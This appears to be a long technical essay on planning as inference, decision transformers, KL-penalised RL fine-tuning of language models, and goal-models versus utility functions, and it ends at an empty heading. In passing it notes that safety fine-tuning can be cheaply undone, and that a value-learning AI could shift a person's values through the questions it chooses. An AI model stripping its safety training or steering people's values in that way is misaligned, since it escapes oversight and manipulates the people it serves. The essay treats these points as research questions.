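This happens because assuming success changes the agent's beliefs about the coin as well as its action. If the agent gambles and is assumed to succeed, it has almost certainly won, so the probability of winning rises from 50% to 99.75%. Levine explains that the agent in effect assumes it can influence the world's dynamics, with a penalty that depends on how much it changes them.

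Suppose the agent could load the coin to win 99.75% of the time, but the KL divergence between the loaded coin and the fair one were subtracted from its expected reward. The expected reward would be 2.985 and the penalty 0.676, leaving 2.309. This is the logarithm of 10.07, the value that assuming success gives the gamble. The agent therefore plans as if it could load the coin, subject to this penalty.

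Subtracting 3 from every reward gives the safe action a 13.5% chance of success and the gamble a 50.1% chance. If these chances were real, gambling would be right. For a person who only wants to be warm, success is a real event, so for a single choice, inference correctly favours the action most likely to achieve it. The mistake comes from turning rewards into imaginary probabilities, which exaggerates large gains and almost ignores large losses.

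Designers often multiply rewards by a constant above one to make an agent's choices closer to optimal. But if the agent assumes good luck, the multiplication makes its choices worse.

| Rewards multiplied by | Gamble, assuming success | Gamble, dynamics held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.6% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 78.7% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.7% |

Levine's solution is to infer the actions while holding the dynamics fixed. Plain inference values an action at

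r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. With fixed dynamics, this becomes

r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

so the agent averages the values themselves, not their exponentials. The gamble is then worth 0 and the safe action 1, and the softmax gives the safe action 73%. The agent still gambles 27% of the time because the method rewards random choices. Levine calls the solution "a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from plain inference. An active inference agent that knew the odds would also give the safe action 73%, because it would predict each result without assuming success and would have nothing to learn from the coin.

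### Fixed plans and policies that react

Tasks with several steps raise a further problem because a good plan may depend on how earlier chance events turn out. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers have used "planning as inference" for several different calculations. Some find the most probable trajectory, while others find the fixed sequence of actions that does best on average across chance outcomes. These give the same answer when nothing is random, but neither finds the best policy for reacting to chance events.

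Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues derived a type of inference that does find this policy, along with an approximate algorithm for large problems. They tested the algorithm on 5,000 small random problems. It did better than the other types of inference when chance played a large part, but worse than exact versions of the older methods when chance played a small part. In another test, the agent could simplify its environment so that it had to react less, but doing so reduced its reward. The new algorithm kept the full reward of 1, while a planner that looked for the best fixed sequence of actions simplified the environment and got 0.33.

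Nuijten and colleagues combined this correction with their epistemic priors. It does not make an agent refuse the gamble, although they describe it as penalising plans that depend on luck. For a single choice with rewards at their usual scale, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' planner maximises the average of exp(reward), so it would always gamble. It would switch to the safe action only if the rewards were multiplied by less than about 0.24. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues treat this multiplier as a way to adjust the planner's attitude to risk, which becomes neutral as the multiplier approaches zero.

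Correcting the optimism at the usual scale therefore also requires holding the dynamics fixed. Nuijten and de Vries do so for this reason in their agent that learns its own model of the world.

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) infers a probability distribution over whole policies without using a success variable. A policy's probability depends on its expected return, the total reward it would earn on average. Because the method averages over chance outcomes before assigning probabilities, one lucky outcome cannot make a bad policy look good. The agent's choices vary because it is uncertain which policy is best, not because it gets a bonus for acting randomly.

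### Paying to depart from default behaviour

In some problems, an agent really can influence outcomes that look random. Todorov introduced a class of these problems in 2007, and *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) showed that solving them amounts to minimising a KL divergence. This approach is called KL control.

The agent starts with default behaviour p(s′|s), the probabilities of moving to each next state if it does nothing in particular. It can replace these with any other probabilities u(s′|s), but it pays the KL divergence between the two. The value of a state is then

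V(s) = r(s) + max over u of [Σ u(s′|s) V(s′) − KL(u‖p)]

The best u multiplies each default probability by exp(V(s′)) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Substituting this into the equation and writing z(s) for exp(V(s)) gives

z(s) = exp(r(s)) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′)

The maximum is gone, and z appears only in a weighted sum, so the equation is linear. The agent can plan by averaging, without comparing actions.

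For example, suppose someone walks along a path, and by default moves one place left or right with equal probability at each step. They will take two steps, and will get a reward of 3 if they finish two places to the right and 0 otherwise. At the end, z is 20.09 for the rewarded place and 1 for the others. One step earlier, z is the average of its values at the two places the person could reach next, which is 10.54 if they are on the right and 1 if they are on the left. They should therefore take the first step to the right with probability 10.54 / 11.54, or 91%. If they do, they should go right again with probability 20.09 / 21.09, or 95%.

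When a task has no fixed end, KL control requires finding the principal eigenvector of a matrix, an efficient computation, according to *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen, 2014). KL control is harder to apply to robots, because their positions and speeds vary continuously. Matsubara and colleagues therefore represented a robot's continuous state with a smaller set of hidden states. Their method is exact only for simple systems and approximate for more complex ones. Kappen and colleagues also used approximate inference for a block-stacking task and a cooperative game that were too large to solve exactly.

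*Optimal Control via Combined Inference and Numerical Optimization* (2021) states that the central assumption of KL control is that all randomness in the system comes from noise in the agent's control inputs. The person on the path satisfies this assumption because only their own choices are random. A motor that turns slightly more or less than instructed can also satisfy it, because changing the instruction shifts the whole range of likely movements.

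The coin in the gamble does not meet this condition, because the agent cannot change its odds. If the agent treated the coin's 50% chance of winning as default behaviour that it could change, KL control would value the gamble at 2.309, as assuming success does. Nuijten and colleagues state more generally that inference without any corrections is KL control. Assuming success is therefore reasonable when the agent controls the randomness but too optimistic otherwise.

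A KL penalty can also be useful when there is no risk of misjudging luck. For example, it can keep a language model from changing too much while it is trained to get higher rewards.

### Asking a model for a high return

The decision transformer, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2021, learns to plan in a similar way from recorded behaviour. Researchers train a neural network to predict each action in a record from the situation and the total reward that followed. To use the network, they specify a high total reward and carry out the actions it predicts. They don't have to specify a model of the world or a value function. But the network conditions on a good result, so it has the same weakness as an agent that assumes success.

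If the records contain many choices between the safe action and the gamble, a network asked for a return of 3 will always gamble, because the safe action never returned 3. It will get 0 on average. If asked for a return of 1, it will always choose the safe action. The user therefore has to know which returns the network can reliably achieve.

Sometimes asking a network for a realistic return still fails. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions, one of which always returns 1. Another returns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The training data come from an agent that chose at random. Among the records with a return of 1, two thirds used the reliable action and one third used the gamble. A network asked for 1 copies these proportions, so it averages −0.17, although the reliable action would always have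 returned 1. More data would only make it copy the proportions more accurately.

Paster and colleagues tested a decision transformer on this problem and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and some of the training data came from a player who always played there. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, making a tile worth 128 earned a reward of 1. The researchers compared the decision transformer with conservative Q-learning, an established method that learns the values of actions, and with their own solution, ESPER. The table shows each method's best average return over three training runs, out of a possible 1.

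| Task | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives a lower average return for the decision transformer in Connect Four, at most 0.2, so the size of its disadvantage there is unclear. The weakness is clearer in the other tasks. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% of the records to all five million steps did not improve the decision transformer but brought ESPER closer to the requested returns.

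Paster and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data, a network using this kind of method can reliably achieve a goal if and only if knowing that the goal was achieved in a record does not change the probabilities of what the world did at each step. This is Levine's requirement of fixed dynamics, applied to data. The goal of a high return usually does not meet this condition, because a high return is evidence of good luck.

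ESPER replaces each record's return with one that passes the test. It sorts the records into groups, using training that penalises any grouping that helps to predict chance events. It then labels each record with its group's average return and trains a decision transformer on these labels. In the example with the safe action and the gamble, one group could contain all the gambles, labelled 0, and the other all the safe choices, labelled 1. No record would then be labelled 3, and a network given a target return of 1 would choose the safe action.

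The proof applies to decision transformers in 2026 as much as in 2022, since a larger network trained on the same kind of returns will still learn from lucky records. The weakness is easy to miss because the usual tests, such as Atari games and simulated walking, involve little chance. It matters more in tasks such as driving or conversation, where much depends on what other people do. ESPER also has limits. It must learn a reasonably good model of the world, and its results depend on how good the grouping is. Paster and colleagues tested it only on returns, and warn that averages may suit other goals less well. For example, if the goal is a picture of the desired result, the average of several pictures may not show anything the agent could achieve.

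## Fine-tuning a language model towards a target distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and so to every possible reply to a prompt. It first learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting large amounts of text. Developers then often fine-tune it by sampling replies, giving each one a numerical reward, and adjusting the model to make high-reward replies more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which of two replies a person would prefer.

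Many developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. If π₀(x) is the probability of reply x under the original model, r(x) is its reward and q is the trained model's distribution, training aims to maximise

J(q) = E[r(x)] − β KL(q‖π₀)

where the average is over replies drawn from q. This is KL control with the original model as the default behaviour. In this literature a smaller β means a stronger preference, the reverse of its meaning in the conversion of utilities.

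### Deriving the target

Writing out the divergence and collecting the terms gives

J(q) = −β Σ q(x) log [q(x) / (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

The weights π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) do not add up to one, so we divide them by their sum, Z:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖π*)

The first term is the same for every q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

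Suppose a model has three possible replies to a prompt, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Expected reward | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Target, β = 4 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| Target, β = 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 3.00 | 2.98 |

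With β = 1, the reward multiplies the weight of the second reply by 2.7 and that of the third by 20.1. A reply's weight is also higher if the reply was more probable under the original model. The first reply starts out 14 times as probable as the third, an advantage equivalent to 2.64 units of reward when β = 1, but only 0.66 units when β = 0.25.

### Reward training as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the penalty changes what kind of problem fine-tuning is. Without it, the best model gives the third reply every time. They call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly and training explored every reply. They cite earlier work in which reward training made models less fluent, less varied or more repetitive at tasks such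 as translation, summarisation and writing code.

They say that training with the penalty updates a prior on evidence. The prior is the original model, and the evidence is a success variable like the one in control as inference. If we subtract 3 from every reward, the three replies have success probabilities of 5%, 14% and 100%. The original model then succeeds 11.9% of the time, and Bayes' rule gives the β = 1 row of the table. The negative of J is a variational free energy. It is 2.60 for the original model, and training can lower it to 2.13, which is the surprise of success under the original model.

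This view has the advantage of separating the choice of target from the method of reaching it. For example, a developer could leave the model unchanged, sample replies from it, and keep each reply with a probability equal to its probability of success. The kept replies would follow π* exactly, though getting each one would take about eight samples. Korbak and colleagues also consider an absolute rule, such as never swearing. The target is then the original model's distribution with all swearing replies removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one.

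Their main argument is that reward training degenerates without the penalty, while generative distributional control, which minimises a divergence instead of maximising a reward, works about as well as reward training with the penalty. They conclude that both methods succeed because they match a distribution. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) develops this into the claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a special case of distribution matching.

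The Bayesian reading does not determine how strong the evidence should be. Setting β to 0.25 has the same effect as observing four independent successes, but Bayes' rule gives a developer no basis for choosing between one success and four. Korbak and colleagues accept that their account gives little guidance on such settings. They also do not explain why expected reward has been observed to rise roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula does predict this in one case. If the rewards of the original model's replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the target for any β has an expected reward σ√(2 KL) above the original. However, these targets are for different values of β, and a training run need not pass through them.

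### Rewards from a checker

Developers now often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer to a problem and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Fan (2026) extends the Bayesian account to this method in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*. The target distribution has the same form, and only the source of the reward is different.

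*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works out what happens as β shrinks. Suppose the first of the three replies is wrong and the other two are correct.

| | Reply 1 (wrong) | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Target, β = 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

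The limit is the original model conditioned on being correct. With no penalty, every mixture of the two correct replies would earn the same perfect score, including one that always gave the same reply. Even a very small penalty singles out one mixture.

The second reply stays five times as common as the third in every row. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) see this as a flaw in the target. A correct solution that was rare before training stays rare relative to the common ones, however weak the penalty. When rewards differ and β is small, nearly all the probability goes to one reply, as in the first table. They suggest giving rare good replies extra reward. In this example, adding β log 5 (1.61 when β = 1) to the third reply's reward would make the two correct replies equally common. They report that their method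 made the outputs of language models and a molecule-design model more varied without reducing quality.

The target cannot explain every failure, however. Researchers often measure a model's range by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Dymetman cites several studies in which training improved single attempts but lowered pass@k for large k, sometimes below the original model's. Yet the target always has a higher chance of success on each problem than the original model (54% against 30% in the example with β = 1), so it also has a higher pass@k. If a trained model has a lower pass@k than the original on its training problems, it has therefore not reached the target. If its pass@k is lower on new problems, it may have generalised badly.

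The penalty has had mixed results in practice. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety keeps falling without a penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) finds that pass@k declines both without a penalty and with the standard one.

### Where training departs from the formula

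A neural network may be unable to represent π*. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid, and compares two imperfect models. The first produces valid outputs 93% of the time and closely resembles the original model conditioned on validity. The second produces valid outputs 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single output. In this example, the second model does better on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064. Reducing β to get more valid outputs can therefore push a model that cannot represent π* towards a few outputs.

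*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. KL(π*‖q) penalizes a model much more heavily than KL(q‖π*) does for missing some good replies. This fits Dymetman's example, because the order matters only when the model cannot match the target.

Developers also have to estimate the penalty from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines two estimators that both give the right divergence on average. K1 is the logarithm of q/π₀ for each token. K3 is π₀/q − 1 − log(π₀/q), which is less noisy. To train the model, developers need the divergence's gradient, which is how the divergence changes as the model changes. The gradient they get depends on whether they subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises directly.

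| Estimator and position | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

The last row is the version in GRPO, the method that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. For a single token, the gradient of this penalty is that of KL(π₀‖q), the divergence in the opposite order. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, derive the optimum for a penalty in that order:

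q(x) = β π₀(x) / (λ − r(x))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the three replies were single tokens with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, this penalty with β = 1 would lead to probabilities of 0.23, 0.12 and 0.65, compared with 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42 for π*. With β = 0.25, the third reply would get 0.91, not 0.998. The same value of β therefore means different things in different training programs.

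Shah and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The version with the correct gradient did better than the others, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. Developers often save time by training on replies from a slightly older copy of the model, but then none of the four versions has a correct gradient. Some developers omit the penalty, so π* is no longer the optimum.

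Without a fixed π₀ in the objective, the target distribution changes as the model does. Huang and colleagues show that, with rewards of 1 and 0, the target of each ideal update is the current model's distribution conditioned on the reply being correct, which preserves the proportions among correct replies. Real updates use a limited number of samples, so they shift those proportions slightly, and the next update starts from the shifted model. To isolate this effect, they trained a model repeatedly on its own replies, all with the same reward. Its parameters should not change on average, but under a condition they state, the expected entropy of its replies falls. Pólya's urn and the frozen lake agents behaved the same way.

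Huang and colleagues propose penalising only changes in the proportions among correct replies. In their tests, a small model trained this way was more accurate than one trained with an ordinary penalty of similar strength, and its correct answers stayed varied. Models trained with no penalty did better on problems like those in training but much worse on harder competition problems.

Two methods with the same target can also change a model in very different ways. In Fan's experiments, GRPO and the older method PPO produced almost identical updates when the sampled replies stayed close to the original model. A third method, which imitates replies in proportion to exp(r/β), changed the model in quite different directions. Fan states that the equivalence covers the methods' targets and the form of their updates, and that practical algorithms only approximate the formula.

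### Whether the target is a goal

π* is a distribution over replies, not over future states of the world. Korbak and colleagues themselves note that their account has no notion of state. The formula resembles the distribution over plans in active inference, where a prior for habits multiplies exp(−G). But an active inference agent calculates G from what it predicts and what it prefers, while r(x) is a number supplied from outside.

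The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose a user asks how to stop a tap leaking, and the third reply recommends a particular washer. If the manufacturer stops selling that washer, a plumber who wanted the tap fixed would recommend something else, but π* still gives the reply a probability of 0.42 until someone collects new rewards.

Turning the target into a goal in this sense would require adding a state (whether the tap is fixed or leaking), a model of how each reply affects that state, and a preference distribution over states that stays the same when the model changes. The reward of a reply would then be its expected log-preference. Suppose the preference distribution gives "fixed" a probability of 0.95, and the three replies lead to a fixed tap 10%, 40% and 90% of the time. With β = 1, the target gives the third reply a probability of 0.29. If that reply's chance of fixing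 the tap drops to 10%, its probability under the target falls to 0.04, although the preference distribution has not changed.

Some rewards already depend on results. For example, a checker that runs tests on a program scores it by what it does, regardless of how its code looks. A model might also learn to predict the consequences of its replies because this helps it earn reward, and it could then have something like an internal goal. The formula describes only the behaviour that training aims for, so we cannot tell from it whether this happens.

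States do enter when the model acts over many steps, for example by running a command, reading the output and choosing another command. Fan's version for this case is

π*(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s. An action can now become more probable because of where it leads. For this to be optimal over a whole task, Q must also subtract the penalties that the model will pay at later steps.

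The problem of luck also returns when a model acts over many steps. With a single reply and a fixed reward, the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens, so treating training as inference introduces no false optimism. But when a website or a user can respond unpredictably, multiplying the probabilities of whole histories by exp(r/β) would make lucky responses more probable too. Fan's formula avoids this because Q averages over the possible responses using their actual probabilities.

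If the designer also bases the reward only on the final state, exp(r/β) has the same role as a preference distribution over final states. A model trained this way comes much closer to having a goal over future states than one trained on ratings of single replies, although its behavior before fine-tuning still influences every step.

### Language models as atypical active inference agents

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) considers pretraining, where there is no reward. It compares pretraining to perception, since the model adjusts itself to fit its input. It also counts the model's outputs as actions, because people follow the model's advice, publish its text and connect the model to other software, and some of the results end up in the data for later models.

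Kulveit and colleagues think language models are atypical because they lack a fast loop from action to learning. In 2023, developers trained a new generation about once a year, and each model learned little about its predecessor's effects on the world. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close this gap in three increasingly direct ways: training new models on text written by old ones, fine-tuning models on their conversations with users, and updating them continuously. They predicted that models would then become more agent-like and learn to change the world to match their predictions. They also expected models to become more self-aware, because seeing the effects of their actions would help them identify themselves, just as someone watching dozens of security cameras can most easily find themselves on the screens by waving a hand.

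In the interview with Filan, Kulveit agrees that pretraining also lacks anything like the fixed priors that keep an animal warm. Later training partly makes up for this by giving the model fixed beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Kulveit expects fine-tuning to have shallower effects than bodily priors, because it changes a predictor that has already learned, whereas bodily priors are present from the start of a person's learning about the world. Filan points out that people can undo the safety fine-tuning of very large models for less than $100. In Korbak's thesis, using human feedback from the start of pretraining tended to work better than using it only in fine-tuning, which gives some support to the point about timing.

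Filan also objects that the loop closes whenever a model runs, because each token it produces becomes part of its input. Kulveit largely accepts this but compares it to short-term memory, which disappears without changing what the model has learned. Research from 2025 strengthens Filan's objection. Fan draws on work by Wakayama and Suzuki and by Reuter and colleagues, which indicates that suitably trained networks can approximate Bayesian learning from examples in their input without changing their parameters. A model that runs a command and reads the error message could learn from its own action in this way. In that work, however, the examples did not come from the model's own actions. Fan also notes that adding examples to the prompt often fails to help models like DeepSeek-R1 and can make them perform worse.

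Training with verifiable rewards creates a different feedback loop, in which the model's own outputs change its parameters many times in a single run. Kulveit and colleagues considered earlier reward training a minimal version of such a loop, because nothing that happened after release fed back into it. The results since then support their prediction only weakly. Models do become better at reaching correct answers, but a reward directs this improvement, so it is not evidence that reducing prediction error would be enough. Dymetman takes the loss of variety as a sign that such training mainly concentrates probability on solutions the original model could already find.

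The loop also depends heavily on what the model can do at the start. In one of Fan's tests, each reply and its reasoning had to fit into 1,024 tokens. In 99.2% of the groups of replies, every reply earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from in those groups. Switching off the separate reasoning and doubling the limit reduced the share of such groups to 60%.

In Huang and colleagues' experiment without differences in reward, the model learned only to predict its own outputs, which is closer to what *Predictive Minds* describes. Its outputs became more predictable only because they became less varied, the language model's equivalent of staying in a dark room. This suggests that closing the loop is not enough to produce agency without a reward or a fixed preference, although a richer loop might still be enough, since the experiment gave the model no outside world to change.

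Most of these studies trained models on mathematics problems, where a reply has no effect beyond its score. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on long tasks with lasting consequences. One copy would learn from its own actions, and the other would learn from recordings of the first, with the same rewards. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the first copy should be better at recognising the effects of its own actions, and at finding another way to reach its goal when the usual one is blocked.

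## Goal-models as an alternative to utility functions

Fine-tuning gives a language model a target for its replies, but the model may or may not also represent a state of the world that it is trying to reach. In February 2026, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed in *On Goal-Models* that we think of intelligent agents' goals as such representations. A goal-model is the same type of internal representation as an agent's world-model, but it represents how the agent wants the world to be rather than how the world is.

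The idea of goal-models comes from predictive processing, the family of theories about the brain that includes active inference. These theories treat both beliefs and goals as generative models of observations and actions. Beliefs mainly predict what the agent will observe, and goals mainly "predict" what it will do. Because the two have the same form, we can ask how far an agent's beliefs are from its goal and whether it is getting closer. A utility function gives each state a score but does not describe a desired state to compare with the present one.

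### Global but shallow, local but deep

Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A utility function is global because it covers every possible state of the world. To make that practical, people usually define it with simple features that exist in almost any world, such as how much of certain goods a person consumes. A goal-model describes in detail how the parts of an outcome fit together, but may give little guidance about worlds very different from the one it describes.

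Ngo's example is the goal of building a great cathedral. The architect has a sense of the ideal building, including how its parts should suit each other, and cannot reduce it to a separate quality score for each part. Suppose the architect wants the nave and the towers to match. Their goal-model assigns a probability of 0.45 to a Gothic nave with Gothic towers, 0.45 to a Romanesque nave with Romanesque towers, and 0.05 to each mixture. Adding a score for the nave to a score for the towers cannot represent this preference. The two matching designs together contain one nave and one set of towers in each style, and so do the two mixtures. Both pairs therefore have the same total score, so the matching designs cannot both score higher than both mixtures.

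This limit applies to simple utility functions, but not to all utility functions. The logarithm of the architect's distribution is also a utility function, and it assigns about −0.80 to each matching design and −3.00 to each mixture. Any difference between goal-models and utility functions must therefore lie in how an agent stores and uses them.

A commenter on Ngo's post compares the difference between a goal-model and a utility function to the difference between a program and a table of its outputs. Both give the same output for every input, but only the program shows how the outputs are produced. The commenter thinks this matters most in an "ontological crisis", when an agent discovers that something its values depend on does not exist. Suppose the architect is building the cathedral to honour a saint and learns that the saint never lived. A table of scores for ways of honouring the saint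 would be useless, but the architect could use a goal-model that also represented why the saint mattered, perhaps as an example of generosity, to find something else to honour.

A local goal-model is weak because real choices often involve outcomes far from the ideal. Builders have to choose between a chance of one cathedral and a different chance of another. Ngo thinks it is the wrong question to ask which an architect would take, because great artists refuse to compromise. But suppose a tall spire has a 30% chance of bringing down the tower, while a short one is safe. The ideal shows that the tall spire is better if it stands. To decide whether it is worth the risk, the architect also has to compare the short spire with a collapsed tower. If the tall spire is worth 1 and a collapse is worth 0, the architect should build the short one if it is worth more than 0.7. A utility function provides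 numbers like this.

### Steering towards a goal, and the role of identity

Ngo argues that agents often steer instead of comparing outcomes. The idea draws on Demski's distinction between selection, in which an agent compares options and picks one, and control, in which it keeps correcting a single course of action. For example, a rocket locked on to a target checks whether it is on course and adjusts, without calculating how bad it would be to miss on either side.

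Ngo thinks control works best close to the goal. A chief executive can try to keep a company on a stable upward path, but a school student who hopes to become one first has to select a plan. Another commenter objects that in Demski's scheme the student is still using control, because they can try only one career and must rely on a model to predict how it will go. Selection would be more like a dancer performing six dances for a coach, who then picks the best. Distance from a goal therefore seems to be separate from the ability to test several options, and Ngo needs to distinguish the two.

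Steering also has a problem, because local corrections don't necessarily define a ranking. An architect designing a cathedral might lighten any design that looked heavy and brace any that looked weak, and so alternate between the same two designs forever. Repeating a cycle is harmless in walking, but it would keep the architect from ever finishing the cathedral.

If agents select goals before they steer towards them, they need some basis for the selection. Ngo suggests that a further control process provides it: people maintain an identity, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful", by choosing goals and plans that fit it and avoiding evidence against it. Identity therefore fills a gap in hierarchical models, where no higher level sets the preferences of the top one. Because identities are about oneself, people pursuing their own might struggle to cooperate. Ngo's solution is for many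 people to adopt identities that lead them to act together, as a "distributed agent".

A commenter asked where identities come from, and why people prefer some self-fulfilling prophecies to others. The reply was that new identities fit with older ones, and that the whole structure ultimately rests on what the brain's chemistry rewarded in the past. An established identity can still withstand severe punishment, as when people endure torture without giving it up. This account is plausible, but it makes reward the origin of goals again, so identity explains how goals persist better than why people have them.

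### What the proposal leaves undefined

Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate" and admits not knowing what a world-model is. Ngo compares the usual definition, a generative model of observations, to defining a parliament as something that generates laws, which is correct but omits the disagreement and bargaining that produce them. A mind may likewise contain many partial models that sometimes conflict, and the definition does not explain how they combine to produce a single prediction.

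One candidate is the probabilistic dependency graph, a network of probabilities whose parts may contradict each other. The parts are combined by finding the single distribution least inconsistent with all of them. Suppose one part of the architect's mind gives an 80% chance that the stone will arrive by May, and another gives 40%. If the two count equally, and inconsistency is the sum of the KL divergences from the combined forecast to each part's forecast, the best compromise is 62%. Ngo distrusts a single measure of inconsistency for the whole mind and would prefer conflicts to be settled mostly between neighbouring parts, but gives no rule for this.

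The proposal also doesn't specify how to measure the distance between a world-model and a goal-model, or how an agent should plan with them. A commenter offers the decision transformer as a toy example. It pursues a desired result without a utility function and may be unable to estimate its chance of success. The commenter notes that the decision transformer also treats correlation as causation, so the simplest working goal-model shares the weaknesses of planning by assuming success.

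### Goals as predictions that depend on the agent

A related definition treats an agent's goals as the events in its model of itself that are likely, but only if the agent acts to bring them about. A goal is then a self-fulfilling prediction. To check whether an event is a goal, we can compare its probability when the agent acts as it expects to with its probability when the agent does nothing.

| Event | If the agent acts as expected | If it does nothing | Goal by this definition | Does the agent want it? |
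|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking tea this afternoon | 95% | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| The sun rising tomorrow | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | No | Yes |
| Wearing out a pair of shoes by walking to work | 90% | 1% | Yes | No |
| Winning a national competition | 5% | 0% | No | Yes |

The definition is attractive because it separates what an agent brings about from what it merely expects, as the first two rows show. The other two rows show that it isn't sufficient, because it counts foreseen side effects as goals and leaves out ambitions that will probably fail.

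We could handle the shoe example by adding the condition that an agent with a goal should look for another way to reach it when the usual way fails. If the kettle broke, the tea drinker would boil water in a pan, but someone whose new shoes never wore out would not start scraping the soles. The competition example is harder because the competitor expects to lose. Either their goal is not a prediction, or they have a second, more optimistic prediction as well.

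### Learning what people value

If goals are predictions, it may be hard to infer what people value from what they do. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), Kulveit gave a best guess at how human motivation works and discussed what it would mean for value learning, in which an AI system infers human values and acts on them. In this picture, a person's motivations affect the world only through a hierarchy of generative models that also contains their beliefs, so motivations and beliefs can't be cleanly separated.

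Kulveit gives the example of someone whose model strongly predicts failure and suffering. That person may act in ways that lead to failure, because this makes the prediction come true. An AI system that inferred values from behaviour might conclude that the person wanted to fail, and help them fail.

Ordinary decision theory already has a version of this problem. Suppose two students can each put a unit of effort into revising for an exam, and neither does.

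| | Value of passing | Believed chance of passing without revision | Believed chance with revision | Expected gain from revising, before effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 1 | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Second student | 10 | 20% | 25% | 0.5 |

Neither gain is worth the effort, so the students behave the same way. The first doesn't care much about passing, while the second cares a lot but thinks revision is useless. A helper should leave the first student alone and show the second that revision works. If the second student believed that revising would raise their chance of passing to 80%, the expected gain would be 6, and they would revise.

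A commenter raised this kind of objection to Kulveit, noting that Jeffrey-Bolker rotation already shows how the same behaviour can fit different combinations of beliefs and values. The predictive account would add something only if there were no separate value to discover. In that case, a third student might fail because "I will fail" acts as both a forecast and a target. Evidence that revision works would not necessarily help this student, who would have no separate wish to pass and so no reason to act on the new belief. Most people who expect to fail say they would rather pass, which suggests they do have such a wish, though it might belong to another part of the mind.

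The other half of Kulveit's argument treats a mind as many subsystems that each track something, such as hunger or social status. Each subsystem may be more like an agent with a utility function than the whole person is. The person's behaviour then depends on how the subsystems interact, and it may not maximise anything. Something similar can happen in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Together, the two players can produce a series of outcomes that matches no single set of preferences.

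An AI system that learns a person's values by asking questions could choose those questions carefully to give some of the person's subsystems more influence than others, and so change the values it was supposed to discover. If the system instead copied the person's whole decision-making process and gave it more computing power, some subsystems might gain more than others, which would change the balance between them. Social motives are a further difficulty. If one member of a close group of five mostly wants what they imagine the other four want, studying that person alone could be harder than studying the whole group.

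The commenter was less worried about minds with many parts, and thought it would be fairly easy to serve a collection of agents once someone found a fair way to divide benefits among them. This seems right if each subsystem has stable preferences. But it doesn't address Kulveit's other concern, that values may be undefined in situations a person's models don't cover. Ngo's local goal-models would have the same gap, since an architect's ideal cathedral doesn't determine what the architect would want in a world without buildings.

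### Aligning beliefs instead of goals

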